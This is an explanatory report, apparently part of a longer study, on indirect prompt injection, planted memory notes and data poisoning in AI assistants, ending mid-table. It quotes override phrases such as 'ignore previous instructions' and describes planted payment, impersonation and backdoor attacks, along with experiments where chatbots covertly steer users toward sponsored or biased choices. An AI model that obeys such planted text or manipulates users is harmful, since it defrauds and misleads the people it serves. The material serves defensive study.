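A list of memories helps only if the user looks at it and can tell which ones are false. One example in Microsoft's own screenshot is "User thinks Microsoft is the best company". The wording doesn't show whether the user said this or a website planted it.

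Asking the user for confirmation before saving would make a planted note easier to catch, but the request would have to show the exact note and its source rather than ask a vague question. One of Dash and colleagues' attacks waited for a common reply from the user, such as "yes", before telling the agent to save the note. It was the most successful attack on OpenClaw, with 68% of the notes saved.

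Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This might expose the note, but an assistant that has learned to treat a website as authoritative may cite it as the reference. Checking saved memories wouldn't reveal changes to other lasting settings, such as the Custom Instructions that Ryu and colleagues altered to put flaws in code.

### Is it more like adware or search spam?

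Microsoft compares these planted notes with adware, which is software that keeps showing unwanted advertisements on someone's device. Both arrive without the user's consent and persist. A user who clicks a button for a summary also gets a promotion, which stays until somebody finds and removes it. A planted note is less dependable for the advertiser than adware, because it is only text that the model may ignore. But when it works, the user sees what looks like impartial advice, whereas a pop-up is easy to recognise as advertising.

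Microsoft also compares planting memories to "SEO poisoning", the manipulation of search results. This fits the companies' motives, since they want the same visibility as sellers who compete for places in AI search answers, and they use similarly cheap tools. But outsiders can't see a planted note in someone's account, whereas a spam page is public, so rivals can report it and a search company can remove it from everyone's results. A company that plants notes needs a separate click from each person it wants to influence, but taking down its website wouldn't help anyone who had already clicked.

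## How common are planted instructions on the web, and do they work?

Microsoft's count of promotional memory prompts covered only links in email. Other teams have searched the open web for planted instructions of any kind. They found that such instructions are rare, many are pranks or protests, and models seldom obey them. But these searches cover only some of what an attacker might plant.

### Searching 1.2 billion pages

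In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly a website, although a large site can use several.) Having a language model read every page would have cost too much, so they compiled 3,963 phrases that often appear in planted instructions, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and used software to search for them all at once.

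The phrases appeared 27,860 times. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases, so the researchers checked the matches by hand, in groups that shared the same text and setting. They kept only matches meant to instruct an AI system, which left 12,075 instances (43%) on 9,676 pages. However, they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, because such phrases would not ordinarily appear there.

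The share of pages with a planted instruction was therefore:

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 = 0.000008, or about 8 pages per million

The share of hosts was similar, at about 11 per million (285 hosts). Both figures are minimums because a phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages, and text inside images.

The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The extra cases help show what planted instructions look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched only for pages that contained the phrases. One instruction, to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. That is half of all hosts in the combined data, and more than three times as many hosts as the whole Common Crawl search found.

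Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the planted instructions in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supply material to someone else's platform, such as employers posting job adverts, and 1.8% came from users' comments. The kettle seller, whose product description is on the shop's website, would belong to the 17.6%. Popular sites generally had fewer planted instructions, but even very popular job boards and shops had elevated rates.

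### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by their apparent aim.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protect content or personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Put an odd phrase in a reply or a job application |
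| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the task and do something else |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, or treat this page as the best source |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The counts in the table add up to 20,249 because many instances have more than one label. For example, a copyright notice followed by a request for random numbers counts as both protection and disruption. The researchers class all disruption as "offensive", but some of it clearly comes from site owners who want AI companies to leave their work alone.

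The 1,521 attempts to manipulate a reputation are the most similar to the kettle seller's hidden passage. Even here, fewer people are trying it than the count suggests, because 541 of the attempts come from a single website that told AI systems to treat its pages as authoritative. Only 48 instances promoted a job candidate.

Many of the instructions are old. Most of the affected pages in Common Crawl had Internet Archive copies from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those copies already contained a planted instruction. This check covered only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it doesn't show how quickly such text disappears. When the researchers visited live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary parts of the page were gone.

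### How many can a reader see?

About 87% of the instances were invisible to readers. Most were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and the structured data that sites supply for search engines. The rest were hidden by styling, such as tiny letters or text in the same colour as the background.

Only 236 instances (1.5%) were definitely visible. The researchers couldn't check the remaining 11%, mostly because the text was no longer there. Among the instances they could check, 98% were hidden.

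Some of the text counted as hidden may be readable with effort. The researchers included any text whose contrast with its background was below a common accessibility minimum, and many people can still read text that is slightly too pale. This affects only the instructions hidden by styling, not the 70% that were in places browsers don't display.

### How often did models obey?

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly picked 100 different instructions and, for each, a page that contained it. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms: plain text, the HTML source, the server's full response including headers, and a structured outline of the page as a browser draws it. They asked for a summary each time, which gave 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

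It had done so in 81 trials, or about 1.6%.

| Models | Trials | Obeyed | No usable answer | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The closed group contained only two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's seed-2.0-mini, so its 0.6% may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

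Models followed planted instructions most often when given the page as plain text, in 3.9% of trials overall and 8% for small models. The rate was 1.1% for both the HTML source and the outline, and 0.2% for the full response. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or a block styled to be invisible, which suggests that it isn't part of the article. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues but keeps the sentence, mixed in with the ordinary ones.

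The low rates for the longer forms partly reflect failed trials. A page's source can be longer than a model can take in at once, and about 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the full-response trials produced no usable answer. These failures lower the measured rates without showing that the model resisted the instruction. Excluding them raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so they explain only a little of the gap with plain text.

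The 3.9% rate for plain text may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, as Saxton's extractor removed the comment on the council page. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 instructions remained in the plain text. If some were removed, models obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions they received.

In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by warning about the page and then switching to German as instructed. This is likely because the instruction stays in the model's input after the model notices it, so it can still influence everything the model writes after the warning. Codex did much the same with the hidden problem in Howard's algebra quiz.

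The 1.6% reflects both the models' resistance and the quality of the instructions, most of which were crude and may never have been tested. In Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests, GPT-5.5 rarely obeyed one request until its wording was refined, and then almost always did. The trials also covered only summaries, so they can't show what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

Combining the two main findings gives a rough idea of the risk from existing instructions. If an AI service summarised a billion pages chosen at random, it would obey a planted instruction about 130 times:

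1,000,000,000 × 0.000008 × 0.016 = 128

Many of those answers would contain obvious nonsense. But people don't ask about random pages, and attackers can use search engine tricks to put a page in front of the people they want to target.

### What Google found

Google, which has its own AI products to defend, published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software looked for phrases common in planted instructions, Gemini classified each match by purpose, and people reviewed the results. Google mostly found pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that directed them to a page that never finishes loading. Some page authors were trying to help by giving AI systems context to include in a summary.

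A few instructions tried to steal data or delete files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also found 32% more malicious instances in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33, which might be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

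A newer search found few attacks in headers. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents, examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. Headers addressed to AI systems came from 7,959 sites, but nearly all of them just pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues counted every page, so one site could add hundreds of instances to their much higher total of 7,887 header instances.

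Andrews also tested three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code. By default, they detected the instructions in the test headers but didn't follow them. When the user asked them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. A careless request can therefore make a model much more likely to follow planted instructions.

### Cases from security companies

Security companies have described individual cases in more detail. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and AI security, published 12 cases. The report also describes an earlier find, an advert for military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. If a checker had obeyed, shoppers would have seen the scam. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a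 real ad checker.

Unit 42 grades each instruction by what its author seems to want, regardless of how likely it is to work. A hidden line that tells an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even on a page that no system with a database is likely to read.

Forcepoint, which sells software that blocks such pages, published ten cases in April. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes one that tells an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal and gives exact steps. Sewani concludes from this detail that whoever wrote the instructions intended them for immediate use, but doesn't report that any agent sent the money.

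Sewani also argues that similar wording on different sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their instances, but they found no evidence of coordination. People may be copying a well-known phrase. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

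Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July, has better evidence of an organised operation. The company, which sells cloud security, found a website with fake documentation for a Python package. Hidden text told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The same person or group had ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and tried it with 26 models, using no real money. Four paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page asked for payment in its visible text as well as its hidden text, because the scam also targeted human programmers. Zscaler doesn't report a test without the hidden text, so the visible text alone might have fooled some of these models.

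A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing the site as DeBank's official address. GPT-5.4 treated the fake site as genuine when given it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given it alone. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what tests in a sandbox can show. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price on the site and may have come from earlier schemes.

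### Why the counts don't add up

These accounts agree that planted instructions exist on live websites, that most are simple, and that many reuse the same few phrases. None documents a person who lost money or received a false answer because an AI system followed a planted instruction.

Their counts can't be added together, because they measure different things.

| Account | Where the researchers looked | What they counted |
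|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl archive, plus targeted searches | 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Several Common Crawl archives | A 32% rise, with no totals |
| Andrews | Headers in a tenth of a newer Common Crawl archive | 30 sites |
| Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 | The company's own security data | 12 cases and the glasses advert, plus percentages without totals |
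| Sewani | The company's own security data | 10 sites |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites the company had found | 2 campaigns |

Some cases also appear in more than one report. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both describe the PayPal instruction, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both describe a fake running-shoe shop. The three searches of Common Crawl may have counted some of the same pages.

Unit 42 classes 37.8% of the planted instructions it found as visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues put the share at 1.5%. Part of the difference is that half of Khodayari and colleagues' instances were in headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list among its delivery methods. Unit 42 also counts a line in a page's footer as visible, even though few readers look there.

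All four security companies sell protection against planted instructions, so they have reason to pick alarming examples. The pages they describe are real, but a dozen striking cases can't show what a typical case looks like.

### The site owners' case

Unit 42's list of suspect addresses includes scam shops, a fake betting site and a post on Bailey's personal blog. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey says the blog has a hidden instruction because OpenAI copied its posts for training without asking. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but obeying it is voluntary, and Bailey says AI companies deliberately ignore it. Blocking the companies' network addresses works only until they use new ones.

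Bailey therefore proposed ending every post with a hidden instruction for the model to print the word "cabbage" 100,000 times. In the version Unit 42 found, the number is five million. The aim was to waste the AI company's computing time. Bailey also hid the instruction from screen readers so that it wouldn't disturb blind visitors. Bailey hoped that if enough sites made their text unreliable in ways like this, AI companies might start asking for permission.

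Other site owners make similar arguments. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* credits Bailey with the idea and describes adding a hidden request for a sea shanty to every page, which shows how the same wording can spread without organised tooling. Heydon Works' *Poisoning Well* points out that authors usually can't withhold work on the open web from AI companies without also withholding it from human readers.

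The complaint about consent is reasonable, but the method seems likely to affect the wrong people. Software that collects training text normally just copies the page, without using a model that could follow the instruction. The instruction could have an effect if the developer then used a model to clean up the text, as Graf and colleagues did in their experiment. Otherwise it is more likely to reach an assistant that somebody has asked to summarise the post, and that person has done nothing to the author. Bailey wasn't sure the idea would work and felt guilty about the energy it might waste.

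Defensive instructions affect the person using the AI system in different ways. A request not to train on a page does not harm a summary of it. Hidden tests in job applications and ICML's hidden prompts for reviewers affect only people who let an AI system write for them, though some employers may allow that. An instruction to produce nonsense can spoil the answer an innocent user receives, so it fits the definition of content manipulation even when the motive is protest.

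An instruction to AI systems can also protect the reader. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 put one at the top of its report, telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them.

### What the searches miss

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. Google says that planted instructions have appeared on social media too, and has left them for a separate study. The crawl also doesn't cover private email or shared documents, although some of the most serious demonstrations, including EchoLeak, began with an email. Only the sender, the recipient and the companies that handle the messages can check them for planted instructions.

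A website can also show one page to AI visitors and another to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. These servers already try to tell visitors apart, but the headers don't show whether they serve different pages to AI systems. An attacker targeting one assistant could show it planted instructions while showing the crawler a clean page, and none of these searches would find the instructions.

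The largest gap is probably misleading content that contains no instructions, because it has no telltale phrase to search for. A fake review of a kettle looks like any other review. Tang and colleagues studied a Chinese promotion network that had published about 466,000 articles, while Khodayari and colleagues found only 1,521 instructions that tried to manipulate a reputation. The studies covered different parts of the web, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that sellers rely much more on ordinary-looking text than on hidden commands.

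## Do users notice when an answer has been manipulated?

A planted page or note does harm only if someone acts on the answer it produces. A user might instead notice that something is wrong, open the sources or ignore the advice. Experiments with secretly biased assistants suggest that many people do none of these, and that people who suspect a bias are often swayed anyway.

### Assistants with a hidden political bias

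In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, to talk to a chatbot about politics. Each person got a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers didn't tell anyone that the chatbot might be biased.

In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants sent only about five messages on average.

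The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. Every sentence in such an answer can be accurate, so checking the facts wouldn't expose the bias.

Afterwards, 54% of the people who had talked to a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. The researchers found no sign that these people had shifted less than the others, though a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. The 54% may overstate how many people spotted the bias, because some would probably suspect a neutral chatbot of bias too.

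### Assistants that sell

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products before an imaginary purchase. They told it not to lie. By varying which product it favoured, they estimated that the steering decided the choice for about 36% of participants. It had a significant effect even on the 61% who noticed it, though a smaller one than on those who didn't.

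In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a more realistic test with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways.

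| How the software promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |
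| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The last column gives the average share of a person's guesses that were right, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chatbot. Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, yet only 22.3% of the people in that group reported any bias. Sponsored choices were most common after conversations in which the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. Shoppers may be on guard against exaggerated praise, but it is harder for them to notice when an assistant undersells a book they don't know.

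These readers may not have lost anything. The sponsored books were among the best matches for each request, so they may have been as good as the rest. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. However, many participants can't have cared much about their choice, because more than 60% of every group had taken the dollar the first time.

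*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which users were more clearly worse off. While helping people plan a trip to Paris, a chatbot praised one real hotel warmly and gave another a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had lower Google ratings. Of the 30 people who got no warning, half chose the worse hotel, even though they could have looked up both listings. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 120 of all 150 participants flagged none of the manipulative ones. Some may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to flag it.

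Advertising can improve people's opinion of an answer. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants rated replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than replies without adverts, although an automatic judge scored replies with adverts lower in a separate test. Most people shown adverts noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions.

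### From the laboratory to a planted page

All these researchers controlled the chatbot's standing instructions, which applied to every message. Their results therefore show most directly what a company could do with its own assistant. An outsider who plants a page has much less control, because the software may not retrieve it, the model may ignore it, and genuine pages may contradict it. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, models followed planted instructions in only 1.6% of trials, so a planted page would persuade far fewer shoppers than the 61.2% in the e-book experiment.

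But once planted text skews an answer, the reader is in much the same position as these participants. A weaker bias may also be harder to spot. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide that it was trying to persuade people, it influenced fewer of them, but only 14.6% reported any bias.

Researchers can't give people dangerous advice to see what happens, so they measure milder effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about health, finance and public policy, then asked participants to commit to an action and pledge some money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country, so a finding about e-books may not hold for medicine.

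The comparison group in those studies read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The experiments therefore measured what a conversation adds to slanted text, which may be less than the full effect of the slant.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that the number of manipulative tactics a model used didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly reports no correlation between tactics and how much people's beliefs changed in 1,035 conversations about everyday advice. Software that looks for manipulative phrases could therefore miss some of the most influential conversations.

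### Do people learn from bad advice?

Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of the questions with an assistant, and then answered those five again.

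When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each discussion, people learned to follow an assistant more often if it had always been right (67% of the time) than if it had always been wrong (21%). Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

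The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing between the two options. People who ask an AI for advice are often in a similar position because they tend to ask about things they don't know. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of a compromised cybersecurity chatbot, reports that people found the compromise especially hard to recognise when the subject was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle.

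Users also get little feedback outside the laboratory. A customer who buys the recommended kettle seldom finds out how the others would have worked, and most of Ryu and colleagues' volunteers submitted code with planted flaws that wouldn't stop it from running.

### How often do people open the sources?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from March 2025 for 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't, and they stopped browsing after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without.

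Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, and people might click less after those searches even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But the summaries weren't assigned at random, so the data can't prove that the summaries caused people to click less.

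The 1% figure is also approximate, because the researchers reran the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed, and counted clicks only on the first three sources. Many of the searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

People may skip an answer's sources even when their task is to judge its accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most answers. Twelve students are too few to give reliable rates, and some may have already known the answers to questions such as why leaves change colour.

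Opening a source exposes some kinds of manipulation but not others. If hidden text gave the chatbot a false price, the visible page will still show the real one. But a fake review will match the answer that came from it, so a reader who opens it may trust the answer more. To catch that kind of manipulation, readers need to check an independent source, and citation clicks don't measure how often they do.

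### Do warnings help?

Chatbots seldom warned shoppers about the risky shops described earlier, but researchers have tested several warnings of their own. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, labels and an advance warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also tested the two groups about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

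The label in Tang and colleagues' advertising chatbot was a small blue "Sponsored" link below the reply. About half of the 58 people shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it. Several instead asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to stop.

Warnings about a specific message look more promising. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, a cartoon dog barked when software detected manipulation, named the suspected tactic and asked the person to reconsider. People who could dismiss this alert followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, versus 71.7% for people who got no warning. Four of the 30 chose the worse hotel.

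Two other approaches had less certain effects. People who had to write a reply to the alert before continuing followed the steering 63.0% of the time, and those who read a briefing beforehand followed it about 60% of the time. Neither rate was clearly different from the rate with no warning, and the groups of 30 were too small to rank the methods. The dog also flagged about four harmless messages per person, so it may have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

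The largest effect comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. About half of them saw on-screen warnings that marked manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the motive behind it. Belief in the chatbot's position rose by 3.3 points out of 100 among people who saw the warnings and by 15.3 among those who didn't. Some participants may have reported a smaller change because the warnings made the study's purpose obvious.

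A more serious problem is that the warning system took its explanations of the chatbot's tactics and motives from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real attacker wouldn't provide. When the researchers asked a model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A correct explanation may help a great deal, but the researchers had no dependable way to produce one for an unknown attack.

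Knowing about AI may help a little. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less on the conservative topics. The evidence elsewhere in the study was weak, and people who know about AI may differ from others in ways that could explain the result.

### Losses traced to manipulated answers

Documented losses are rare. The best-recorded harm to real people is ICML's rejection of papers connected with reviewers it had caught by planting hidden prompts. The rejections were a penalty rather than an attack, but they could be traced because the organisers knew exactly what they had planted and where to look.

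In other cases, such as the PhantomRaven thefts and the payments to the scammer behind the fake Python documentation, no one has proven a link between the loss and a model's answer.

A customer who bought the kettle with the bad lid would have trouble proving what happened. She would first have to suspect the chatbot rather than blame the manufacturer or bad luck, but as Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard told Communications of the ACM, "You don't see anything beyond what the system shows you." She would then need a copy of the answer and a record of the pages the chatbot read, as they were that day. If she asked again, the chatbot might recommend something else, and the seller might have removed the hidden passage by then.

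Even complete records wouldn't show what she would have bought otherwise. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot merely listed those books first, and 61.2% did when it tried to persuade them. If the persuasion put nobody off, the share of those buyers who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway was:

26.8 ÷ 61.2 = 0.44, or about 44%

No individual buyer could tell whether they were in that 44%. The researchers could measure the effect only by comparing buyers with a similar group whom the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade. A shopper on the open web has no such comparison, so we would expect few losses to be traced to manipulation even if this kind of harm were common.

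## Which defences work, and who has to apply them?

People seldom notice a manipulated answer, so most of the protection has to take effect before they read it. Each part of the process has to be defended by whoever controls it. The model's developer controls training, the company that builds an application controls what the model reads and what happens to its answer, and website owners control what strangers can post on their pages.

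Some defences are fixed rules, which give the same result every time, such as a setting that blocks all images from unknown servers. A fixed rule can close a browser flaw completely, whatever the model writes. Other defences are learned filters, which score how closely something resembles an attack. They lower the attacker's success rate but still miss some attacks and flag some harmless content. Neither fixed rules nor learned filters detect false claims that sound plausible.

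### Screening training data and testing for backdoors

Only the developer can screen training data, and the poison is a tiny part of it. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset held as much text as 155 million of their poisoned documents, and 250 of those were enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose a filter catches 60% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones:

155,000,000 × 0.001 = 155,000 clean documents flagged

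250 × 0.6 = 150 poisoned documents flagged

Picking out the 150 poisoned documents by hand would be hopeless, but the developer can delete everything the filter flags and lose only a thousandth of the data. That leaves 100 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with that number in the experiments. A mediocre filter could therefore be enough, but an attacker who knew about it could plant 625 documents so that 250 get through.

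The filter's accuracy in this example is invented, and real accuracy depends on what the attacker plants. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web text, the rewriting removed almost all the planted gibberish but left most claims about brands. Running a model over the whole dataset is also expensive. The file checks that some dataset maintainers adopted after Carlini and colleagues' warning are cheaper, but they can't show whether the original file already contained planted content.

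Anyone with access to a finished model can look for a backdoor by trying possible triggers, but there are too many to try them all. If a trigger is two words in order, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possibilities. At 100 prompts a second, the search would take about 290 days, and a third word would make it 50,000 times longer. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but hard if it writes a program with a subtle flaw.

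It makes more sense to test likely triggers, such as company and product names that the intended users will type. The FloatDoor backdoor stayed almost dormant on an auditor's computers, which is a good reason to run these tests on the kind of machine that will run the model.

### Choosing sources and removing hidden text

One defence is to let an application retrieve pages only from an approved list. This works well for a narrow tool, such as a hospital assistant that answers from the hospital's own guidelines. A general search tool restricted in this way would exclude most small businesses and recent news.

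Search tools can favour sites with a good reputation, but many of those sites let anyone post. Liu and colleagues got a single article into AI answers by publishing it on a site that the tools already cited often. A tool could also require several sources to agree, but this would raise an attacker's costs only a little. The same researchers paid a vendor $14, and it published on five sites in under half an hour.

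A shop has an easier task, because it knows who wrote each piece of text on its website. It could let its chatbot take prices and colours from the sellers but safety claims only from test certificates. This would require some programming and make the answers less complete. Most of the chatbot plug-ins that Kaya and colleagues studied couldn't distinguish the site owner's text from a stranger's.

An application can also render each page as a browser would and keep only the text a reader could see. This would remove nearly all the planted instructions found so far, because 98% of those that Khodayari and colleagues could check for visibility were hidden. Rendering takes more computing than extracting the words, and this filter may also remove useful material, such as image descriptions or answers that appear only when someone clicks on a question.

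Attackers could respond by writing in plain view, which worked in about half of Lian and colleagues' tests.

### Training models to separate data from instructions

Developers can train a model to treat what it reads as information, not instructions, and keep working on what the user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training a model this way with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which writes malicious instructions for the model to practise resisting. If this training went too far, the model couldn't help someone fill in a form, because it would ignore the form's instructions.

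Companies also add defences in the application. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the defences around its assistant Gemini. Software trained on past attacks first checks emails and files, and can remove one bad email while letting Gemini answer from the others. Google then surrounds the remaining content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in that content. If a defence blocks something, the user sees a notice with a link to an explanation.

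These filters can remove innocent material. An email from a security trainer about planted instructions may look much like an attack. A crude filter that blocks suspicious phrases would be wrong more often than right on the open web, since 57% of the matches in Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search weren't planted instructions.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that such measures can ever remove the problem. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping commands and data apart. But a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It has no built-in separation between commands and data, so training and reminders are attempts to add one.

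David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority. He advises organisations to limit the damage an attack can do, and not to use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

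Companies that sell these models say much the same. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

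Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI runs its own indirect attacks and reports how often the model resists them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also use attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, and report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The table shows all results as attack success rates. It includes figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and the Claude figures come from The Decoder.

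| Model | OpenAI's own attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
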